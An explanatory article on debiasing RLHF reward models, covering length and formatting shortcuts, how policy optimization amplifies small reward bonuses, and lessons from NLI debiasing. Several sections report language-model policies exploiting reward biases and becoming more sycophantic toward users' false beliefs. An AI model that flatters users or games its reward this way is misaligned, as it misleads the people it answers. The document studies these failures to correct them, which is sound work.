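# Debiasing reward models during training with counterfactual data and causal objectives

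## What a reward model learns and how a bias gets in

A reward model is a language model that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a number instead of text. The number is meant to represent how good the response is. Developers of chat assistants train reward models because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. In the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on example conversations. They then train a reward model on comparisons between responses, and finally train the language model, now called the policy, to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern for this procedure, the reward model was trained on comparisons for about 33,000 prompts and the policy was then trained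 on 31,000 prompts, according to Lambert (2025) in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

The policy is trained on the reward model's score rather than directly on people's opinions, so an error in the score becomes an error in the policy. One especially common error is rewarding surface features, such as length, bullet points or agreement with the user, that happen to go with the preferred answer in the training data. A feature is spurious when it predicts the preference label in that data without making the response better. Debiasing a reward model means training it so that its score stops depending on spurious features, ideally while keeping everything else it has learned about quality.

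### From preference pairs to a score

The training data consist of preference pairs. Each pair contains a prompt, the response a judge chose, and the response the judge rejected. The judge may be a paid rater or another language model. Some datasets use cruder signals. For example, one of the three datasets that *A Long Way to Go* (2023) studied took its labels from StackExchange upvotes.

To turn choices into scores, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of pairwise contests from 1952. It sets the probability that response 1 beats response 2 at

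P(1 beats 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two scores, and the sigmoid σ squeezes their difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the reward model so that the judges' actual choices become as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss:

loss = −log σ(score of chosen − score of rejected).

Suppose a reward model gives the chosen response a score of 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the model's probability for the judge's choice is 0.69 and the loss is 0.37. If the two scores were swapped, the probability would drop to 0.31 and the loss would rise to 1.17. If the scores were equal, the loss would be log 2, or about 0.69. The size of the gradient with respect to each score is one minus the probability, so the correction is stronger when the order is wrong (0.69) than when it is right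 (0.31).

The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. Adding 5 to every score for a prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so a score of 1.2 has no meaning by itself. The loss also has no term for why the chosen response was preferred.

Developers turn a language model into a reward model with a small change. They add a linear layer that converts the model's hidden state (its internal vector of numbers) at the last token into a single score. Lambert notes that they usually train for only one pass over the data to avoid overfitting.

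Some reward models compare two responses directly instead of scoring each one. Such a pairwise model takes the prompt and both responses, marked A and B, and outputs the letter of the better one. The probability it assigns to "A" is its estimate of how likely the first response is to win. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, trained a pairwise model and randomized the order of the responses so that position could not predict the label. The pairwise form is more flexible, since it includes the Bradley–Terry model as a special case, but it is trained on the same labels and can learn the same shortcuts.

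### Counting tokens

Liu and colleagues give a simple example of a shortcut. If the chosen response is the longer one in 80% of a dataset's pairs, a model can reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

On such data, a model that gives a fixed bonus b to the longer response and ignores everything else has an average Bradley–Terry loss of −0.8 log σ(b) − 0.2 log σ(−b). This is lowest at b = log 4, about 1.39, where it is 0.50, compared with 0.69 for a model that has learned nothing. So a model can get a good part of the available improvement from length alone, without reading the prompt, and the loss does not penalize it for doing so.

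Real preference data are usually less lopsided. In the pool of human comparisons that *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) audited, raters chose the shorter response in 40.3% of pairs, which leaves at most about 60% for the longer one. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found hardly any skew in its data, with chosen responses averaging 956 characters and rejected ones 940. Filtering can move the figure a long way, though. When *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* kept only a tenth of its pairs, selected with a data-valuation method named TracIn, the shorter response won in 80.6% of them. That is the 80% shortcut again, pointing in the other direction. (These are counts of labels. They do not show how heavily a model trained on the pairs would rely on length.)

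Length can also go with real quality, which makes it harder to fault as a shortcut. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), a study of rubrics and preferences as ways of grading, the longer output was also the better one in 99.3% of human comparisons. Annotators later judged pairs again after the outputs had been rewritten to reverse which was longer. By one estimate, they had originally chosen the better output 20.3 percentage points more often than an even split, and 13.3 of those points were associated with length, leaving 7.0. The interval around the remaining share is very wide (6% to 57%), and rewriting an output to a new length may also change its quality. Still, raters asked to judge quality appear to be judging length to a considerable extent.

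*A Long Way to Go* found in 2023 that reward scores correlated strongly with output length. On two of its three datasets, reinforcement learning raised the policy's reward mainly by making its outputs longer, and the reward barely improved among outputs of similar length.

### One answer, with and without bullet points

We can describe the problem with a length bonus more exactly in causal terms. For example, an answer to a question about resetting a router can be written as a paragraph or as a bulleted list, with the same steps in the same order.

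A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow wherever one variable directly affects another. In Liu and colleagues' graph of preference data, the prompt and the two responses together determine a quality signal, which is how well each response meets the request. The responses alone determine an artifact, such as length, bold type, or stock opening phrases. An arrow runs from quality to the preference label, but it is uncertain whether a second arrow runs from the artifact to the label. A reward model that gives extra reward for bullet points scores responses as if the second arrow existed.

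A counterfactual is what would have happened if one thing had been different, such as the score a bulleted answer would have received as a paragraph, with everything else the same. Rewriting the answer as a paragraph and scoring it provides that number. If the reward model gives the list 1.7 and the paragraph 1.5, the bullets add 0.2 to this model's score for this answer. Comparing all the bulleted answers in a dataset with all the others would not isolate this effect, because writers who use bullets may also be more careful or may be answering different questions.

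Invariance requires the gap to be zero, so the model must give both versions the same score. Whether the model should be invariant to bullets is a separate decision, and preference labels alone are not always enough to make it.

### How optimization enlarges a small bonus

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward gap of 0.2 means that the bulleted version should win 55% of the time. Even a gap this small makes a policy use bullets noticeably more often once it trains against the reward model.

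Policy optimization usually aims to maximize

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π is the policy and π_ref the reference policy, normally the fine-tuned model from which training starts. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved away from the reference, and β sets the price of moving. The penalty is there because a reward model is reliable only near the kind of response it has trained on. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the known solution to this problem:

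π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where x is the prompt, y the response, and Z(x) a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Between any two responses Z cancels out. The new odds are the old odds times exp(score difference/β).

Suppose the reference policy uses bullets in 20% of its answers to some prompt, and that bulleted and plain answers are equally good and their rewards differ only by the 0.2 bonus. The starting odds of a bulleted answer are 1 to 4.

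| β | Factor on the odds | Share of answers with bullets |
|---|---|---|
| before optimization | 1 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 40% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 65% |
| 0.05 | 54.6 | 93% |

Halving β has the same effect as doubling every score. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair of responses identically and still produce different policies, as *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out.

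The table describes an ideal optimum. Developers use several methods to approach it or something like it, and the effect of a small bonus depends on the method. In best-of-N, which involves no training, the policy writes N responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Only the ranking matters, so in the example above the size of the bonus is irrelevant, and a bulleted answer is selected whenever the sample contains one. That happens 59% of the time with N = 4 and 97% with N = 16.

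Proximal policy optimization (PPO) samples responses from the current policy and scores each with the reward minus a KL penalty. A second network, the critic, estimates the expected score, and PPO makes responses that score above this estimate more likely. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops the critic. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and subtracts the group's mean score from each. The form in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) then divides by the group's standard deviation, which can inflate a trivial bonus. If one of four equally good answers gets a bonus for using bullets, its normalized score is about +1.7 and the others' are about −0.6, whether the bonus is 0.2 or 0.002. In real groups, answers also vary in quality, which increases the standard deviation and weakens this effect.

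Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains no separate reward model. It applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the policy itself, with β log(π/π_ref) in place of the reward model's score, so the policy directly learns any skew in the preference pairs. A corrected reward model can still help if developers use it to label the pairs.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company's production models had begun to put goblins and gremlins into their metaphors, and that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI staff traced the habit to a reward signal for an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, that signal tended to score outputs with a creature word above outputs to the same problem without one. The personality accounted for 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of goblin mentions, but the habit also grew in samples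 without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI attributes the spread to transfer during training and to the reuse of model outputs as training data. It does not report the size of the bonus for creature words, so the case cannot test the formula, but it shows that an unnoticed preference in the reward for one personality can affect a model's other responses.

### When optimization amplifies sycophancy

Goblins are easy to count. Sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's false belief, is harder to spot and does more harm. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the condition under which optimization makes it worse. Take a prompt that expresses a false belief, and let p be the share of the reference policy's responses that agree with it. Let M_agree be the average of exp(r/β) over the agreeing responses, and M_correct the same average over those that correct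 the user. At the KL-regularized optimum,

change in the share that agrees = p(1 − p) × (M_agree − M_correct) / Z.

(The paper uses β for the inverse of this quantity.) Agreement increases exactly when M_agree is larger than M_correct. Because of the factor p(1 − p), optimization has little to amplify when the model almost never agrees with the false belief. Substituting bullets for agreement in the formula gives the table above.

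When optimization is weak, meaning β is large, agreement rises if agreeing responses score higher on average. Stronger optimization gives more weight to the highest scores. Suppose every agreeing response scores 1, while nine in ten corrections score 0 and the tenth scores 3. Agreeing responses have the higher average, 1 against 0.3, and agreement rises at β = 2. At β = 0.5, the rare high-scoring corrections outweigh the agreeing responses, and agreement falls.

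The gap in scores comes only from labels on comparisons between an agreeing response and a correcting one. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' choices, the average gap has the same sign as the raters' average log-odds of preferring agreement to correction. That average can favor correction even when raters prefer agreement in most comparisons, because a few strong preferences for correction can outweigh many weak preferences for agreement. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) traces a different rater bias from the labels through the fitted reward to the policy, and cautions that its eventual size depends on the model's capacity, the optimization procedure and how the reward varies across responses.

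Shapira and colleagues then measured the gap using open reward models of roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. For each prompt with a user's mistaken suggestion or challenge, they sampled and scored 64 responses under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to be accurate. The agreeing responses scored higher on average on 30–40% of prompts. As N grew, best-of-N selection made sycophancy more frequent on those prompts and less frequent on the prompts where corrections scored higher. A PPO-trained model was also more sycophantic than the model it started from.

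The best-of-N result is good evidence for the mechanism because the measured gap predicted both increases and decreases. The 30–40% figure is less reliable, because deployed systems often use larger reward models and the two instructions may have produced different styles as well as different verdicts. Some of the gap could therefore come from higher rewards for an encouraging tone. The paper also derives the smallest correction that stops the increase, which is to subtract a penalty for agreement from the reward. It does not test this correction, which needs a reliable detector of agreement.

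### Where training can change

Such a penalty doesn't change the reward model itself. To change what the model learns, a developer can add training data, such as a pair containing both versions of the router answer with a tie label of 0.5. The loss on that pair is lowest when the two scores are equal. The developer can also keep the existing pairs but give less weight to those where the longer response won, or add a loss term that penalizes any gap between the scores of the two versions. Another option is to train a second model or output head alongside the reward model to learn the spurious feature, then discard it after training. Finally, the developer can remove information about the feature from the hidden state before it reaches the linear layer.

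Before choosing among these methods, the developer has to decide what the score should ignore, since most of them need a named target. After training the model, the developer has to measure how much accuracy the correction lost, and then optimize a policy against the corrected score to see whether the correction holds. Skipping that last test is risky. When Lamparth and colleagues added a length penalty to the reward during GRPO, the responses became shorter, as intended, but the policy also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions.

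## Deciding which features the reward should ignore

Liu and colleagues prove in their RRM paper that preference data do not always determine which features are spurious.

### Different weights, same labels

For a pair of responses, let S be the difference in quality and A the difference in length, in hundreds of tokens. Suppose a model predicts that a judge will choose the first response with probability σ(w_S × S + w_A × A), where w_S and w_A are its weights on quality and length. If every extra point of quality in the training data comes with 100 extra tokens, then A = S, and the model's predictions on that data depend only on the sum of the two weights. The table compares three models whose weights sum to 2.

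| First response, compared with the second | Weights 2 and 0 | Weights 1 and 1 | Weights 0 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point better, 100 tokens longer (as in the training data) | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| equally good, 100 tokens longer | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| 1 point better, 200 tokens shorter | 88% | 27% | 2% |

All three fit the labels equally well, and they disagree only about pairs that the training data lack. In general, if A = bS + c, then

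σ(wS + α) = σ((w − b)S + A + (α − c)),

so a model can trade a weight of b on quality for a weight of 1 on the artifact without changing any of its predictions on such data.

More data of the same kind does not help in deciding which features the reward should ignore, and neither does testing on held-out pairs. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed this with simulated robots and 52,326 preference pairs in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. Their reward model for a robot that feeds a patient with a spoon ordered 97.6% of unseen pairs correctly. But in most of the training examples, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The model learned to reward a lower signed distance to the mouth instead of a smaller absolute distance, so a spoon behind the patient's head scored better than one at the mouth. The policy trained on this reward succeeded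 60% of the time, compared with 99% for a policy trained on the true reward.

Length and quality are less tightly linked in real preference data, so the labels carry some information about whether length influences judges. But suppose the data clearly showed that judges choose the longer of two equally good answers. A reward model with a length bonus would predict their choices better than one without. The developer would still have to decide whether to train the policy on that preference for length.

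### What can break the tie

Lamparth and colleagues name three kinds of extra information that can help: interventions, gold labels, and an assumption that some relationship stays the same across datasets.

An intervention changes the feature and leaves everything else unchanged. In the example above, padding a single answer with 100 empty tokens would produce the missing middle row of the table. Kim, Oh and Lee, in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, generate such response pairs to separate content quality from verbosity. Someone still has to decide that the padding is worthless, so the intervention needs a trusted label, or at least a trusted rule for making the edit.

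Gold labels come from people who have checked the content, for instance by verifying each claim or running the code. They help most on pairs where the better answer is shorter. If the data have few such pairs, the developer has to collect or write them.

A second dataset can also separate the models if length and quality are related differently in it. Suppose a point of quality there comes with only 20 extra tokens, so A = 0.2S. The three models now predict from 2S, 1.2S and 0.4S, and the labels can distinguish them. This works only if the judges in both datasets weigh quality and length the same way, which is a strong assumption. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) gives a reason to doubt it, warning that users' own objectives can confound preference data. For example, programmers might ask mostly about code and also like short answers. A model trained on their choices could then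 favor short answers to questions about code, even when the user isn't a programmer.

### Features that are only sometimes useful

The features discussed so far have been either relevant or irrelevant, but length is both. Extra text may add a step the reader needs, or it may repeat a point. It may also be hedging, since language models sometimes write more when they are unsure.

Lamparth and colleagues call a feature spurious if the expected true reward does not depend on it once the prompt and the other measured features are fixed. Whether a feature is spurious therefore depends on what else the developer measures. For example, length may be spurious if the developer also measures whether a response covers every required step. Otherwise, length stands in for completeness and counts as relevant. If a correction subtracts too much of a spurious feature, the developer can fix the problem by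 making the correction smaller, but rescaling generally does not help if the correction removes a feature that carries real information about quality.

With agreement, the wrong definition of the target leads to absurd results. If a user says that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, a good answer agrees. If the user says it boils at a higher temperature, a good answer disagrees. A reward model that scored agreement and disagreement equally would fail in both cases. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) defines sycophancy more narrowly, as validating the user's stated opinions instead of giving a neutral, objective response. That suggests a better test, which is to keep the response fixed and change the opinion in the prompt. A correct explanation of boiling points should get about the same score whichever way the user guessed. (Only about the same, because a good answer may also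 need to point out the user's mistake.)

### Ignoring length on every prompt

In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) measured the harm in treating length as entirely spurious. They trained reward models on WebGPT, a set of 19,600 human comparisons of answers to open-domain questions, starting from the 7-billion-parameter model Vicuna-7B. One correction balanced the data so that longer and shorter responses won equally often at each size of length difference. Another, ODIN, used separate output heads for quality and length and discarded the length head. Their own method, adaptive length bias mitigation (ALBM), kept the length head but let its influence depend on the prompt.

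| Reward model | Accuracy | Correlation of score with length | Failures where raters chose the longer response | Failures where raters chose the shorter response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 62.2% | 0.51 | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| ALBM | 63.2% | −0.02 | 30.5% | 46.6% |

Balancing and ODIN nearly eliminated the correlation, but they lowered accuracy and more than doubled the failures on pairs where raters had chosen the longer response. Bu and colleagues call these pairs "length-sensitive" and argue that some questions, such as requests to explain something to a five-year-old, need longer answers.

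That is plausible, but the experiment does not quite show it, because the authors grouped the pairs by which response won, not by what the question needed. Pairs where the rater wanted the extra detail are therefore mixed with pairs where the rater was merely impressed by it. The failure rates also imply that the longer response won in roughly 59% of the test pairs, so always picking the longer response would have been about 59% accurate, only three points below the uncorrected model. Any model that stops relying on length loses some of that accuracy, whether or not the raters were right.

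How much balancing lowers performance is also uncertain. Bu and colleagues found a loss of 3.2 points, while *A Long Way to Go* had reported a fall from 61.5% to 52.6% for the same correction on the same dataset.

ALBM computes the reward as

r(x, y) = q(x, y) + w(x) × l(x, y),

where q is the quality score, l the length score, and w a weight that a third head predicts from the prompt x. Training pushes q to be uncorrelated with token count and l to be strongly correlated with it, while the combined score has to predict the raters' choices. On forum questions about cooking, academia and law, ALBM's reliance on length followed the human pattern more closely than ODIN's did.

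Bu and colleagues then trained policies with PPO and had GPT-4o compare each policy's answers with those of a policy trained on the uncorrected reward model. The ALBM policy won 37% of comparisons and lost 28%, the ODIN policy won 28% and lost 31%, and the balanced-data policy won 25% and lost 45%. Answers from these three policies averaged 228, 206 and 125 tokens respectively, against 261 for the uncorrected policy. These length differences make the results hard to interpret, since language-model judges often favor longer answers. Lamparth and colleagues note that the original ODIN evaluation compared policies at equal length and found an advantage for ODIN. They also note that the ALBM result comes from a single run without reported uncertainty.

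In four further checks, on two other datasets and two other base models, ALBM was more accurate than both other corrections, but in three of the four it was less accurate than the uncorrected model. The evidence suggests that removing length everywhere lowers agreement with raters, and that a prompt-dependent weight recovers much of it. It is still unclear whether the recovered agreement reflects better answers, because w is trained on the same labels as the rest of the model. If raters favor padded answers to legal questions, for example, the model will learn a w that rewards length on those questions.

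### How far to ignore a feature

Full invariance, which makes the reward ignore a feature on every prompt, is the simplest choice. The developer does not have to classify prompts, and one rewritten answer is enough to expose a violation. Full invariance suits features that almost never improve an answer, such as a stock opening phrase, but it discards useful information when applied to length as a whole.

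A weaker requirement is that score and feature be unrelated within each group of similar prompts, while group averages may differ. Suppose legal questions get long answers that score 2 and trivia questions get short answers that score 1. Length and score are then correlated across the dataset even if length has no effect within either group, and forcing the overall correlation to zero could introduce a bias against length. Lamparth and colleagues saw something similar when they applied a published length correction to five already trained reward models. The average size of the overall correlation fell from 0.32 to 0.04, but the average within individual prompts rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. The within-prompt correlation matters more for best-of-N selection, which compares answers to the same prompt. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) tried both conditional and unconditional penalties during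 training, and both did better than an ordinary reward model with a length penalty. This supports correcting for length but does not establish which of the two penalties to use.

A prompt-dependent allowance like ALBM's goes further and lets the feature earn reward on prompts where people seem to want it. This makes sense when the need for the feature varies with the request and the developer trusts the labels in each category. But the allowance rewards good and bad uses of the feature equally. On a prompt with a high length weight, padding earns the same bonus as detail, so a policy can learn to produce whichever is easier.

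Leaving the feature alone is reasonable when the reward model barely uses it or when nobody can say what a correct score would be. Developers need to measure how much each model uses the feature. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on pairs where people had preferred the shorter response even though it had no more formatting. The models agreed with people on between 20.3% and 50.7% of the pairs, so the same correction would be applied to models that differ widely in how often they wrongly prefer the longer response. A model that always chose the shorter response would score 100% on this test, so a high score alone does not show that a model judges quality well. The paper's method, which edits a finished reward model, ranks attributes by their influence on the scores in each new dataset before deciding which to correct.

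### Bias or preference?

Researchers disagree about whether a consistent human preference for some style is an error. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) found a strong correlation between reward and length across 4,000 responses and concluded that it contradicts human intent, since length alone should not determine how helpful an answer is. Bu and colleagues reply, in effect, that length is part of what people want from some answers. *EVALUESTEER* (2025) treats verbosity, confidence, warmth and reading difficulty as preferences that differ between users, and tests whether reward models can follow them. On this view, a reward model's fixed preference for long answers is a fault because it overrides users who want short ones.

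Votes alone cannot determine which features the reward should ignore. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's site for comparing chatbots, acknowledges that the effect of answer style is hard to separate from genuine preference. Some users may judge by length, tone or formatting instead of reading both answers carefully.

Stability isn't enough either. Findeis and colleagues (2025), cited by Lamparth and colleagues, found that a rule favoring the longer response matched 57.1% of human labels in one large dataset and 57.7% in another. That tendency is very stable, but people can also make the same mistake consistently. It would be more informative to tell readers that two versions contain the same information and ask which they prefer. If they still choose the bulleted version, they probably like bullets. If a style instead changes their judgment of something it doesn't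 affect, such as accuracy, that is a bias. Confident wording is a clear example, because people are less likely to notice factual errors in assertive text.

Even when people genuinely prefer a feature, its effect on the reward may need a limit. In the earlier bullet-point example, strong optimization turned a slight majority preference into bullets in nearly every answer, so people who preferred paragraphs would almost never get them. For tastes like these, a neutral default that users can change by asking seems better than a bonus for everyone.

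### A specification for length

For length, the most useful step is to narrow the target until the reward can reasonably ignore it entirely. A developer of a general-purpose assistant might record the decision as follows (the numerical tolerance is illustrative).

| Item | Decision |
|---|---|
| Feature to ignore | Padding: text that a reader could lose without losing information, such as a restated question or a repeated point |
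| Features to keep | Steps, evidence, conditions and caveats that bear on the question, whatever their length |
| Requirement | A response and its padded version get the same score, on every type of prompt |
| Tolerance | An average gap of at most 0.02 in either direction; at β = 0.1, a gap of 0.02 in favor of padding raises its odds by about 22% |
| Exception | If the user asks for a particular length or for repetition, the reward model scores how well the response follows that request |
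| Check on the edits | Two reviewers confirm that the padding adds no information; the developer drops any pair on which they disagree |
| Check on the cost | Reviewers who have verified the content label a separate test set, and the developer reports errors separately for pairs where the longer answer is better and pairs where the shorter one is |
| Reason to reconsider | Readers who know that both versions contain the same information still prefer the padded one |

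## What debiasing natural language inference datasets showed first

Many of the methods for debiasing reward models appeared earlier in work on natural language inference (NLI). An NLI model takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and classifies how they are related. If the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field", then "There are animals outdoors" follows from it (entailment), "The pets are sitting on a couch" conflicts with it (contradiction), and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" may or may not be true (neutral).

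### Guessing the label without the premise

The two largest NLI datasets are SNLI, with about 550,000 sentence pairs based on image captions, and MultiNLI, with about 393,000 training pairs from more varied text. For both, crowd workers received a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) found that the workers had habits that hinted at the label. To contradict a caption, they often negated it or wrote that someone was sleeping. Many of the photos showed dogs, so "cat" was also a sign of contradiction. Length was another clue. In SNLI, the median neutral hypothesis had 9 tokens, while 60% of entailed ones had 7 or fewer. Some habits may have come from the instructions, which used the example of the two dogs and mentioned "animals", "outdoors" and catching a stick.

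A simple text classifier that saw only the hypothesis chose the right label for 67.0% of SNLI's test pairs and 53.9% of MultiNLI's. Always guessing the most common label gives about 35%. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a neural version of this test on ten datasets and beat that baseline on six. On a dataset about semantic roles, their model reached 86.6%, above the best published result at the time, 80.6%.

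The hypothesis-only classifier's success doesn't prove that ordinary models ignore the premise, so Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into pairs that this classifier got right (easy) and pairs it got wrong (hard). The best of three ordinary models scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones, and 87.6% and 64.1% on MultiNLI. It was clearly using the premise to some extent, but the easy pairs raised its overall accuracy considerably.

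### When all the words overlap

A model can also take a shortcut that uses both sentences, by assuming that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of the premise's own words. Given the premise "The judge was paid by the actor", this works for the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge" but fails for "The judge paid the actor". *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced a test set called HANS to detect this shortcut. It has 30,000 pairs generated from 30 templates, and the shortcut gives the wrong answer for half the pairs.

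BERT, then a state-of-the-art language model, scored 84% on MultiNLI after training on it. On the HANS pairs where overlap gives the right answer, it scored between 95% and 99%. Where overlap gives the wrong answer, it scored 16% when the hypothesis reordered the premise's words, 4% when it copied a continuous string of them, and 16% when it copied a complete clause. Guessing would give 50%. On a sample of HANS, three linguists averaged 97% and crowd workers averaged 76%. The crowd workers made about as many errors where overlap gives the right answer as where it gives the wrong one.

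MultiNLI contains few examples that would push BERT to learn more than the overlap rule. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 training pairs that supported the rule and 261 that contradicted it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contained a negation and the hypothesis did not, so a model could classify them correctly with a second shortcut based on negation.

When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, BERT's accuracy rose to 100% in every HANS category, with no loss on MultiNLI. Because the added examples came from the same templates as the test, the researchers retrained BERT with some templates withheld. When they withheld entailed passives but kept non-entailed ones, BERT got 0% of the entailed passives right, and when they did the reverse, it got 0% of the non-entailed ones right. It had apparently learned that all passives take the same label. BERT did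 well on several other withheld templates, including sentences with prepositional phrases, where it scored 97% or more. On another group's dataset of comparisons, accuracy on pairs where overlap is misleading rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

The passives show a risk of adding corrective pairs to preference data. If the bulleted answer loses in every added pair that contains bullet points, the reward model may simply learn to penalize bullets.

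### Editing the examples by hand

For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid people to edit examples instead of generating them from templates. Workers edited the hypothesis in each of 2,500 SNLI pairs twice, once for each of the other two labels, and changed only what was necessary. Other workers did the same with the premise. Three more workers checked each new pair, and the researchers discarded about 9% of the data. The project, which also covered movie reviews, cost $10,778.

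The table gives BERT's accuracy after training on different mixtures.

| Training data | Ordinary SNLI | Edited premises | Edited hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,670 original pairs | 72.2% | 39.7% | 59.5% |
| 8,300 original pairs | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| 1,670 original pairs and their edits (8,300 in all) | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |
| 500,000 original pairs | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% |

With training sets of equal size, including the edits lowered accuracy by 4.3 points on ordinary SNLI and raised it by 20 points on edited premises. The edits also weakened the hypothesis-only shortcut. A model given only hypotheses scored 60.2% on ordinary SNLI after training on 8,300 original pairs, and 44.0% after training on the mixture. The score fell because each original pair has five versions in the mixture, and three of them share a hypothesis but have different labels, so the hypothesis alone can't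 determine the answer.

Editing hypotheses did much less to remove the shortcut. BERT trained only on edited hypotheses scored 47.4% on edited premises. People who rewrite a hypothesis to contradict a premise can repeat the habits of people who write one from scratch. When they turned an entailment into a contradiction, "no" was among the words they inserted most often.

The edited test sets come from the same editing project as the edited training data, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with that kind of edit. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) tested this on other NLI data in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*. They found that adding the edits did not improve generalization and could make models less robust on challenge examples. Joshi and He (2022) explained why in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of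 Counterfactually Augmented Data*. Editors change only some of the features that matter, so a model trained on the edits may neglect the others, and edits that lack variety can strengthen existing spurious correlations.

The evidence from movie reviews is more favorable. BERT reached 85.1% accuracy on Amazon reviews when trained on original and edited movie reviews, up from 80.0% when trained on the same number of reviews that were all originals. The edits also helped on Twitter and Yelp. But in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) criticized minimal edits as too simple, and looser rewrites by a language model did better than the human edits in some of their sentiment tests. For reward models, the cautious reading is that edits reliably correct the feature that editors changed, while any wider benefit depends on the task and on how varied the edits are.

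### Training against a model of the shortcut

Editing is expensive, and in 2019 three groups found ways to use the existing data unchanged. They trained a weak model on the shortcut alone, for example on word overlap or on the hypothesis without the premise. They then used its predictions while training the main model, so that examples the shortcut already solved had less influence on the training. At test time they used only the main model.

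Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (*Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, 2019) multiplied the two models' predicted probabilities. They also tried giving less weight to examples that the weak model got right. He, Zha and Wang (*Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, 2019) arrived at the same product and compared it with deleting the examples that the weak model got right. Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (*End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, 2019) trained both models at once and also applied the method to FEVER, a fact-checking dataset where many labels can be predicted from the claim alone. All results below are for BERT.

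| Study and method | Test without the shortcut | Result there | Result on ordinary data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues, product | HANS, accuracy | 62.4% → 67.9% | 84.2% → 83.0% |
| Clark and colleagues, reweighting | HANS, accuracy | 62.4% → 69.2% | 84.2% → 83.5% |
| He and colleagues, product | HANS reordered words, F1 on non-entailed pairs | 7.8 → 70.9 | 84.5% → 81.7% |
| He and colleagues, deletion | HANS reordered words, F1 on non-entailed pairs | 7.8 → 66.0 | 84.5% → 51.7% |
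| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, product | Balanced FEVER, accuracy | 56.5% → 66.3% | 86.0% → 86.5% |

After He and colleagues deleted the examples that overlap features could solve, BERT went from nearly always predicting entailment to nearly always predicting non-entailment. Its F1 on entailed pairs fell from 67.2 to 10.0. F1 combines how many of the pairs with a given label a model finds with how often it is right when it predicts that label, so a model that always predicts one label on a balanced test scores 66.7 for that label. Gururangan and colleagues had anticipated the problem with deletion in 2018. If a developer removes every contradiction that contains "no", the remaining examples with "no" are mostly neutral or entailed, and the word becomes a new clue to the label. Filtering preference pairs until the shorter response usually wins likewise makes shortness a clue to which response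 is preferred.

The product does better than deletion, but the HANS gains are uncertain. Clark and colleagues noticed large differences between BERT runs. Their uncorrected BERT scored 62.4% on HANS, while McCoy and colleagues' results average about 55% for the same kind of model trained on the same data, a gap larger than the product's 5.5-point gain. The gains in He and colleagues' experiments are much larger, but it is not clear that they come from removing the overlap shortcut. A weak model that saw only hypotheses, and so couldn't detect overlap, raised the score on reordered words to 79.8, more than the overlap features did, though it helped less than they did when the hypothesis copied a string or a clause.

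The drop in accuracy also depends on the main model. When both were debiased using the same overlap features, BERT lost 2.8 points on MultiNLI and an older model that ignores word order lost 13.4. He et al. suggest that a weak main model has little left to learn once training gives less weight to the examples that the shortcut solves.

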